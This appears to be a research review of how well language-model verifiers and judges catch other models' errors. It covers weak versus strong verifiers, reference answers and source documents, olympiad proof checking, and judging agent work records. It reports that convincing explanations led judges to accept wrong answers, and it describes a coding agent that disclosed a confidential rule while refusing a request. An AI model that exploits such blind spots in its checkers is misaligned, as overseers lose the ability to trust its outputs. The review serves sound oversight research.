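Two tests on GPQA Diamond used Sonnet 4.6 as the generator. When Sonnet also verified its answers in the same response, the selected answers were 13.6 points more accurate than the rest. When the weaker Haiku verified them separately, the difference was 32.0 points. The percentages imply that both systems held back about half of the wrong answers, but that self-checking also held back 33% of the correct answers, compared with only 16% for Haiku. This suggests that a separate, weaker verifier can be better than self-checking, although self-checking within a single response is a weak baseline.

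The second comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator. When Sedoc and colleagues replaced the verifier Flash-Lite, a small model from the same family, with GPT-5.5-pro, the difference rose from 6.6 to 17.3 points. Both verifiers held back a little over 70% of the wrong answers, but GPT-5.5-pro held back only 22% of the correct ones, about half the share that Flash-Lite did. However, the system could make up to six attempts per question with GPT-5.5-pro, which gave correct answers more chances to pass.

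The best evidence that independence matters comes from errors that the generator makes every time. Sedoc and colleagues sampled eight answers from Sonnet to each GPQA question. On 12 questions, all eight samples gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote could not have helped. Haiku, instructed to make at least one challenge, led the system to hold back its answers to 8 of these 12 questions, but also to 27 of the 130 that Sonnet answered correctly all eight times. A weaker model can therefore catch some of a stronger model's most consistent errors, though 12 questions is a small sample.

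Sedoc and colleagues explain where a small verifier works by distinguishing reasoning errors from missing knowledge. In their account, the verifier can notice a reasoning error without knowing the answer, but it has to supply any missing knowledge itself.

Their main example is GPT-5.4-mini, which was much better at separating GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers in chemistry (a difference of 46.2 points) than in physics (9.9). They suggest that chemistry errors tend to be slips in a derivation, while physics errors take more understanding to challenge. But judging from the percentages, GPT-5.4 made only about four errors in physics, and the system held back three of them. The difference in physics was small mainly because nearly all the answers were right.

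Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of the distinction because models make more errors on it. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the selected answers were more accurate than the rest by 49.1 points in mathematics and 17.1 points in biology and medicine. This difference would be expected if mathematical errors are mostly faults of reasoning and biological ones are mostly gaps in knowledge. Yet the system held back about 60% of the wrong answers in both subjects, while also holding back 15% of the correct answers in mathematics and 43% in biology and medicine. In this case, if Gemini lacked knowledge, that led it to reject correct answers more often, not to accept more wrong ones.

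### Supplying the evidence

Operators can give a verifier knowledge that it lacks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed only the information given to the judge. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its passages didn't say. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it was given only the answer. Once it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

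Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

Much of this gain of about 20 points from having the right document follows from the task, since nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without reading it. The choice of judge mattered surprisingly little. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, yet the best and worst judges were only about two points apart, with or without the documents.

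A judge can find nearly as many errors when it sees only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the errors. It found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the full source.

Giving the judge a document from a different question raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right document lowered it to 7.5. These RAGTruth figures depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. Under a stricter matching rule, the right document did not help the judge find more errors.

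A reference answer can help or harm a judge, depending on the task. When judges checked short answers to factual questions with one correct answer each, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, more than the relevant background text did (0.852). For news summaries, a reference summary alone did not help (0.552, against 0.565 with no added text), and adding it to the original article reduced balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge tended to reject correct sentences that the reference summary left out.

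With the source available, the verifier didn't have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues took a DeBERTa model trained to judge whether one text follows from another and used it to link each claim in an answer to sentences in the source. A set of rules then searched these links for unsupported or contradicted claims. On RAGTruth, this system found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 5.6 per error-free answer compared with Gemini's 7.5.

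The DeBERTa model did much worse without the links and rules, finding only 64% of the errors. The full system failed on a set of summaries, where it flagged 96% of the faulty ones but also 92% of the correct ones. Summaries reword their sources, and the model treated rewording as lack of support. A small encoder can therefore match a much larger judge when it has the evidence and the answer stays close to the source's wording.

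Kumar and colleagues set numerical thresholds for their predictions in advance. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the expected direction, so the broad difference between judges with and without evidence is better supported than their theory explaining it.

### Telling the verifier what to look for

Instructions can also change what a verifier catches, even when they add no new facts. *Critical or Compliant?* compares three prompts for finding flaws planted in explanations of moral judgments about images. The first, generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined three kinds of flaw (a missing premise, a contradiction and an invented detail) and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the verifier to check for a missing premise. False alarms are the share of sound explanations that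 the verifier flagged.

| Prompt | Missing premises caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Three kinds of flaw defined | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Focus on missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the flaws raised the catch rate for missing premises by 48 points without increasing false alarms. Directing the verifier to look for missing premises in particular raised the rate another 11 points, but the verifier then flagged half of the sound explanations and caught fewer flaws of the other two kinds.

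When the researchers repeated the check five times on 50 explanations with a missing premise, the verifier missed 58% of them every time, so the low rate under the generic prompt was not mainly due to chance. But the results of the second prompt suggest that the verifier could detect many such flaws when given a description of them.

Jin and colleagues found a similar effect with medical images. When a model's second attempt at a question disagreed with an answer it had accepted, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about what the image showed. The same model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a fixed rule used the result to keep or withdraw the acceptance. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. The gain is modest, but it came from the same model and image.

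Writing better instructions requires knowing which errors to describe. The successful prompt in *Critical or Compliant?* named exactly the three kinds of flaw that the researchers had planted, but an operator often won't know how a new generator fails. Han also points out that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones that the generator it checks tends to make, so its catch rate has to be measured on that generator's actual mistakes.

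## Whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch. GPT-4o and 14 open models each answered 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, attempting every problem 64 times. Of these problems, 2,347 were in maths, 1,196 covered college subjects, and 901 tested logic, careful reading or graduate-level science. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, including its own, without reference answers.

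Verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the generators got stronger. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. Most verifiers already accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this share rose slightly with stronger generators.

Although a smaller share of Qwen3-32B's errors is caught, it would have fewer missed errors in total than Llama-3.1-8B if it made less than about 39% as many errors.

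To compare catch rates on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator. Without this filter, many of the weaker generators' errors would have been on problems that the stronger ones always solve.

The drawback is that a problem Qwen3-32B gets wrong once in 64 attempts counts as much as one it always gets wrong. In ordinary use, most of a generator's errors come from problems it often gets wrong, so the catch rate could be higher or lower than 17%.

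The trend persisted when Zhou and colleagues used a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and when they told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first or to check the answer step by step. Catch rates also fell with stronger generators, though apparently less steeply, when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B served as verifiers in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. But the generators were the same 15 models as before, so these tests don't show how hard it is to catch the errors of a generator that reasons at length, as leading models now do.

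### Possible reasons for the drop

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that strong generators' wrong solutions are more coherent. They illustrate this with a problem in which Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 26/36.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even and gave the probability as 100%. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case in which both pick 2 and answered 25/36, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer.

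Qwen2.5-72B evidently could solve this problem, because it did so when it checked Llama-3.1-8B's answer. It missed GPT-4o's error because it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of working through the cases again.

The decline in surface-level errors among stronger generators fits this explanation, but it only shows that two trends coincide. A more direct test would compare catch rates for weak and strong generators on wrong answers without surface-level errors. If the explanation is right, the rates should be similarly low. GPT-4.1-mini, which was used to find the surface-level errors, may also have missed some in the strong generators' answers for the same reason the verifiers did.

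The verifiers may also have been more lenient towards well-written answers, whether right or wrong. This would raise the acceptance of correct answers and lower the catch rate, and both happened. Verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" can't show whether a verifier became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just accepted more answers of both kinds. Comparing AUROC across generators would show this.

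The drop from 68% to 17% may be partly due to similarities between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which come from the same developer. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resemble their own. But catch rates also fell for verifiers from other developers, including GPT-4o, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

Faulty reference answers could also exaggerate the drop. If the reference is wrong, every generator that finds the right answer appears to have failed, so the problem is likely to pass the filter. A verifier that accepts the right answer then seems to have missed an error. This would affect strong generators more, because a larger share of their supposed errors would be correct answers.

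Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the answers selected as wrong were actually correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparison with them failed. Zhou and colleagues guarded against failed comparisons by rechecking rejected maths answers with several programs and two language models. But all of these checks used the same reference answers, so they could not detect a wrong reference.

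### Hard problems mainly cause false rejections

A strong generator's errors could be harder to catch simply because it fails on harder problems. To test the effect of difficulty separately, Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and divided the problems into four equal groups.

Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but the share of errors they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. So for these verifiers, difficulty alone doesn't explain why strong generators' errors were harder to catch. The two verifiers in thinking mode, however, also caught a larger share of errors on easier problems, so difficulty may matter more for current models.

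A verifier can reject a correct answer because of its own mistake, as happened on one of the hardest problems. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The small Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o rejected this answer because it calculated 1/5, overlooking that Bob could return either of two balls of the same colour.

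### A stronger verifier missed the errors too

Strong verifiers also seem to miss strong generators' errors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the stronger verifier added less with strong generators. If only weak verifiers missed these errors, it would have added the most there.

Removing the answers that a verifier rejected usually raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more when the verifier was GPT-4o than when it was Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger, because both verifiers caught fewer errors. With a strong generator, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. On the logic and reading problems, each caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

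Zhou and colleagues grouped problems by how often each generator solved them, so they could compare a strong and a weak generator at the same level of accuracy. The result therefore isn't simply due to strong generators having less room to improve.

Filtering helped weaker generators more. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

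If a strong generator's errors are harder for every verifier to catch, the case against small verifiers is less clear, because replacing one with a larger verifier may achieve little.

But GPT-4o may have been weaker than the strongest generators. On the same 181 problems, it got 95.2% of answers right, barely more than Qwen3-4B's 93.8%, so the much larger Qwen3-32B was probably at least as good at maths as GPT-4o. The comparison may therefore show two weaker verifiers missing a stronger model's errors. Ruling this out would require a verifier at least as strong as the generator.

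### Errors in olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* includes verifiers as strong as the generators. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They found 780 wrong steps, including every step that relied on an earlier mistake. Because people marked the steps, wrong reference answers are less of a concern than in automatic marking.

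The researchers tested 29 verifiers, and the table shows seven of them. A verifier counts as catching a flawed solution if it rejects at least one step, even if that step is sound.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 77.2% |
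| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 16.5% |

The low catch rates of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B fit the view that weaker verifiers miss stronger models' errors. But a verifier's size was a poor predictor of how many errors it caught. Qwen3-8B caught more than twice as many wrong steps as Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large. Qwen3-8B was newer and reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

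The researchers also compared the generators, using the same three models as verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, and its errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch. As a verifier, it accepted nearly everything, and the paper concludes that it could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions, so the difficulty of catching errors doesn't simply increase with the generator's strength. Even GPT-5 caught a smaller share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong steps than of its own or Claude Sonnet 4's. This means some errors are harder to catch even for a verifier that is better at the task than the generator.

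Three generators are too few to establish a trend, and the marking rule may have made Claude Sonnet 4's errors look easier to catch. The model's solutions had the most steps, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong. A verifier that noticed one mistake could therefore get credit for rejecting several steps. A longer run of wrong steps also gives the verifier more chances to notice a problem.

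### Explanations that hide errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. They tested seven generators, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four much larger, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite served as judges.

Each judge first saw only the question and the final answer, and could reason briefly before giving its verdict. It then judged the answer again with the generator's explanation but without extra reasoning. Zhu and colleagues divided the wrong answers by the first verdict. For answers the judge had first accepted, the catch rate is how often the explanation led it to reject them. For answers the judge had first rejected, the catch rate is how often it rejected them again.

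The table compares the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and includes the two clearest exceptions to the general pattern. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Generator | Generator's accuracy | Caught, if first accepted | Caught, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 50.6% | 76.8% |
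| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| MMLU | Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |
| MATH500 | Tulu 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 60.6% | 87.1% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 1.4% | 28.7% |
| MATH500 | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Tulu 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 32.1% | 92.3% |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 10.3% | 40.0% |
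| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 | 66.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% |

On GSM8K, after reading the explanation, the judges accepted about three quarters of the wrong DeepSeek-V3 answers they had initially rejected. Most of the other large models' errors were similarly hard to catch. But a capable model's errors aren't always hard to catch. Llama 4 Maverick answered 90.3% of the MATH500 problems correctly, and the judges still caught about four fifths of its errors.

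The catch rates are based on few errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got only 1.5% of its MATH500 answers wrong. The models also got different questions wrong. Grouping the answers by the first verdict accounts for some of this difference, but DeepSeek-V3's errors may still have been on questions that were harder to judge.

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 at four stages of its training. Between the first and last stages, its accuracy on MATH500 roughly tripled, from 15.7% to 48.8%, but its errors became only slightly harder to catch. The catch rate fell from 72.4% to 60.6% for errors that the judges had first accepted, and from 93.7% to 87.1% for those they had first rejected.

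Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people prefer, makes its errors harder to catch. After this stage, the catch rate for first-accepted errors on GSM8K fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. They suggest that more fluent explanations made wrong answers more convincing. But the paper's two figures for the finished model on the same benchmark, 50.6% and 65.6%, differ by 15 points, so the 11.5-point drop could be noise.

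The explanations didn't help people either. In a test with 40 answers to MATH500 problems, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. They could solve many of the problems themselves, so an explanation added little.

### How solving skill relates to checking skill

A better solver is usually a better verifier, but how much better depends on the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved correlated strongly with its balanced accuracy as a verifier. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation was above 0.9.

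A model's accuracy as a verifier can correlate strongly with its ability to solve problems, yet rise only slightly as that ability improves. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of medium-difficulty maths problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75% as a verifier on them. A model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

On hard maths problems, the relationship between solving skill and verification accuracy nearly disappeared. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems in one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that solving skill starts to help verification only once a model can solve most of the problems. This is plausible, but Qwen3-32B already solved more than half of the problems in this group.

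A gain in balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a verifier rejects fewer correct answers or accepts fewer wrong ones. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models as verifiers on nine benchmarks whose final answers can be marked right or wrong. Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct answers but often accepted more wrong ones. Verifiers that were better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families, but more from their own family and from themselves. Replacing a small verifier with a larger model from the generator's family could therefore raise overall accuracy and still accept more wrong answers.

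The pattern is different for proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. The open models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs, but their rate of false rejections differed by only 1.1 percentage points. This may again be because there is no short final answer to compare.

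The open models may have had the skill to find these errors. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model correctly identified the error in 137 of the proofs with at least one of the 12 resulting prompts, and in 108 with the best single prompt.

These figures show only what the model can find under favourable conditions, because the agent chose the prompts using the same 140 proofs, and some prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them. Still, a model that finds an error under one prompt and misses it under another is able to find it, but not reliably. The same was true of Qwen2.5-72B on the problem about primes.

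*The Future of Facts* found that the gap between checking and producing facts was wider in smaller versions of GPT and Gemini models than in larger ones. How well a small model recalls facts is therefore an especially poor guide to how well it checks them.

Newer models still differ widely in how well their solving skill carries over to checking. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, one at two levels of reasoning effort, on writing university-level proofs and on checking 888 proofs written by various models. Experts with doctoral-level training had marked those 888 proofs. The correlation between a model's score for writing undergraduate proofs and its catch rate, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.6.

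Claude Opus 4.8 showed an extreme gap between writing proofs and checking them. It had the second-highest score on the undergraduate proofs, 59.0% compared with 20.5% for gpt-oss-120B, but it caught only 37.9% of the flawed proofs, about the same as gpt-oss-120B's 38.7%. GPT-5.5, which was best at writing proofs, caught 73.3% of the flawed ones. Its catch rate fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required verifiers to give the right reason for their verdicts, so many of its correct rejections rested on faulty or incomplete reasons.

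### What a test on 2026 models would need

No known test compares the errors of weaker and stronger 2026 models in enough detail to settle the question. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still cited the drop from 68% to 17% as evidence that errors become harder to catch as generators improve. They also noted that nobody had directly measured how this affects reinforcement learning, where the generator changes while the verifier is in use.

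A decisive test would give several generators of different strengths the same problems and have every verifier judge the same wrong answers. Jin and colleagues' experiment on medical images was designed this way, but all six of its generators were small, so the results can't show what happens with much stronger ones.

As Han argues, the errors would have to be ones the generators made themselves, not planted ones. People or a proof-checking program would also have to confirm that each answer was wrong, because with a very accurate generator, even a few incorrect reference answers could account for many of its apparent errors.

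The verifiers should include small models, the generators and at least one model stronger than all the generators. If a small verifier's catch rate fell with stronger generators but the strongest verifier's did not, the problem would lie with the small verifier. If both fell by similar amounts, the errors themselves would be harder to catch. Researchers would also need to record whether each verifier could solve each problem, so that they could separate the errors it missed on problems it could not solve from those it missed on problems it could.

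Finding enough errors to compare generators would be difficult. Researchers would need about 90 wrong answers from each generator to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 50% one at the usual significance level. A generator that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 1,800 problems to produce that many. Harder problems would yield errors faster. Sedoc and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and its accuracy of 45.6% implies about 279 wrong answers. But they used only one verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check GPT-5.5's answers.

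*AdvancedMathBench* comes closest to testing this, with expert marking, recent models and errors that arose naturally. But its main results combine proofs from all the generators, so they don't show whose errors were harder to catch. Kong and colleagues also had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each proof several times, and removed the proofs that were trivial to judge. This would remove most of a weak generator's obvious errors, leaving mainly subtle ones that could look about as hard to catch as a strong generator's.

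## How accurate small verifiers are on different tasks

A verifier with half a billion parameters can match GPT-4o if it has the correct answer to compare with, but one with 9 billion parameters falls far behind the best models when checking a coding agent's work. Much of the difference comes from what information the verifier receives and how much work it takes to use that information.

### With a reference answer

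Chen and colleagues trained xVerify to find the final answer in a long response and match it to the reference answer even when the two are written differently, as with "1000" and "10³" or "alpha" and "α".

The researchers collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets, and used part of this collection for training and testing. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice. People then labelled every response in the two test sets. In the training set, people labelled only the harder maths answers and the responses to which GPT-4o had given two different labels. To teach the verifier about variations in form, the researchers added examples in which they changed the letters of multiple-choice options to numerals, rewrote maths answers in equivalent forms, or used one of more than 1,000 wordings for the sentence that states the final answer. The final training set had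 43,204 examples.

On questions from the training datasets, the smallest xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, was 96.85% accurate. GPT-4o was 96.39% accurate without reasoning first and 96.95% accurate when it reasoned first. The other test set used seven new datasets and included answers from four new models. The table gives results on that set in per cent, with GPT-4o judging without reasoning first. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR.

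| Verifier | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, maths | F1, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 95.5 | 91.9 | 80.0 |
| xVerify 3B | 96.2 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| xVerify 14B | 96.7 | 95.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 94.8 | 87.9 |
| CompassJudger 32B | 92.0 | 84.9 | 72.1 |

The maths accuracy figures make all of the verifiers look better than they are. The published scores imply that only about a fifth of the maths answers were correct, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been about 80% accurate. They also imply that the smallest xVerify caught at least about 95% of the wrong maths answers but rejected at least a fifth of the correct ones. Its main weakness was probably failing to recognise correct answers written in an unfamiliar form.

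Training mattered more than size. On the first test set, the general-purpose CompassJudger models were 66% accurate at 7 billion parameters, 51% at 14 billion and 92% at 32 billion, while the xVerify models ranged only from about 97% to 97.5%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had no special training for the task, so the comparison with it doesn't show that a small verifier would match a large one with the same training.

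### With a reference proof

A reference proof is less helpful than a reference answer, because a correct proof may use a different argument. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested judges on attempted olympiad proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Each judge read the problem, a reference proof and the attempt, then gave its own mark. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

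The main comparison used 200 attempts, 57 of which the experts had passed. The proof counts in the table are calculated from the published agreement and F1 scores. Rank correlation would be 1 if the judge ranked the attempts in the same order as the experts.

| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Sound proofs passed (of 57) | Flawed proofs caught (of 143) | Rank correlation | Cost of 200 verdicts |
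|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 52 | 123 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 45 | 127 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 53 | 118 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 51 | 117 | 0.70 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 52 | 107 | 0.68 | $0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were not measurably worse than the two frontier models at deciding whether a proof should pass, but the sample is too small to rank the top four. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs.

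These judges were cheap but large for answer verifiers. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-31B has 31 billion, about 70 times as many as the DeBERTa models. Gemma did measurably worse than both frontier models. It accepted almost as many sound proofs as Claude Opus 4.7 but missed 36 flawed ones, while Opus missed 25.

The frontier models ranked the attempts better, and Grayzel considers them the safer choice when a system needs graded scores. The difference is uncertain, though. The three cheap judges had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 on the full set of 1,000 attempts, but the frontier models were not tested on that set.

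When a proof had to pass all three small judges, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were sound, compared with 74.4% under a majority vote. However, the stricter rule rejected 22% of the sound proofs, while the majority vote rejected 9%.

Naik and colleagues found that, without reference proofs, open models accepted 13 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than frontier models did. Grayzel suggests that a reference proof leaves the judge with less work to do. That is plausible, but the two studies used different proofs and mostly different models, so the reference proofs may not explain the whole difference between their results.

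### With a source document

MiniCheck-DeBERTa is a version of the large DeBERTaV3 model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. In *VERITAS*, Ramamurthy, Rajeev and colleagues (2024) compared it with GPT-4 Turbo and with verifiers they had trained. The DeBERTa models have about 440 million parameters. All the tests in the table supply a source text, and guessing would score 50.

| Test | MiniCheck-DeBERTa | VERITAS DeBERTa | VERITAS 8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
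|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (claims) | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| HaluEval (questions) | 63.8 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| HalluDial (conversations) | 52.0 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 59.7 | 75.5 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| FinanceBench (financial questions) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 68.2 | 73.9 |

On LLM-AggreFact, the small classifiers came within about 3 points of GPT-4 Turbo. Newer and larger judges have not done much better. Even Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80% when Kumar and colleagues tested it on a sample of the same claims.

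Some of the remaining errors may come mainly from the test data rather than the verifier. On ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, all seven models that Ramamurthy and colleagues tested scored between 58.6 and 60.6. The labels may be unreliable, or the documents may leave room for disagreement.

MiniCheck-DeBERTa, which was trained on documents paired with single claims, did much worse when it had to judge an answer to a question or a reply in a conversation. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained the same encoder on about 120,000 English examples that also included questions, summaries and conversations. Their model scored nearly as well as GPT-4 Turbo on HaluEval and HalluDial, so MiniCheck did poorly there largely because the format was unfamiliar.

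Training helped much less on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Many of the questions require a calculation, which an encoder cannot write out. The 8-billion-parameter generative verifier, which learned to give reasons for its verdicts, was more accurate than either encoder but less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo.

A verifier with a perfect score on these tests could still accept false answers. Suppose a company's 2023 report lists 400 employees, but the company now has 600. If a generator answers that the company has 400, a verifier that sees only the report should accept the answer, because the report supports it.

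Checking an answer against a source document catches departures from the source, but not errors that arise because the source is wrong, out of date or about something else. Such errors can be common, as shown by the wrong answers copied from passages in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### With a record of an agent's work

Agents produce much longer texts than question-answering models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent had met a single requirement. They used 1,615 requirements for research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 for coding tasks, where the record of the agent's messages and actions averaged 49,400 tokens.

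In one example, a coding agent had instructions never to reveal passwords or mention this rule to the user. The agent refused to reveal a password but gave the rule as its reason. A judge decided that the agent had kept its instructions private, apparently because of the refusal.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The last row compares the original human labels with the final ones, which people settled after discussing disagreements.

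| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B was 6.6 points behind the best judge on research reports and 17.8 points behind on coding records. The coding records were seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence in them was often spread over many actions, some of which the agent later undid. The older Llama-3.1-8B is nearly the same size as Qwen3.5-9B but did little better than guessing on research reports, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy.

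The smaller judges' scores also depended on the wording of the instructions. In a test on a fifth of the data, telling Qwen3.5-27B to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised its score on coding records by 11.8 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to prompts, but the same instruction lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models in that test, by 9.2 points.

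Every model tested did worse on coding records, often by more than 10 points, when it had to give verdicts on four or five requirements at once.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different errors. The average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that errors depend more on the judge than on how hard the requirement is. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

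The errors were still far from independent. Independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7% at these accuracy levels, if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made. Some requirements were therefore probably hard for all three judges, or had wrong labels. A second frontier judge would catch many of the first one's errors, but fewer than its accuracy would suggest.

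### Checking programs instead of judges

A program can also check an agent's work as an alternative to a small language model, and it costs almost nothing to run. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the VERITAS classifiers, a large model writes a checking program for each task before any agent has attempted it and without seeing a solution.

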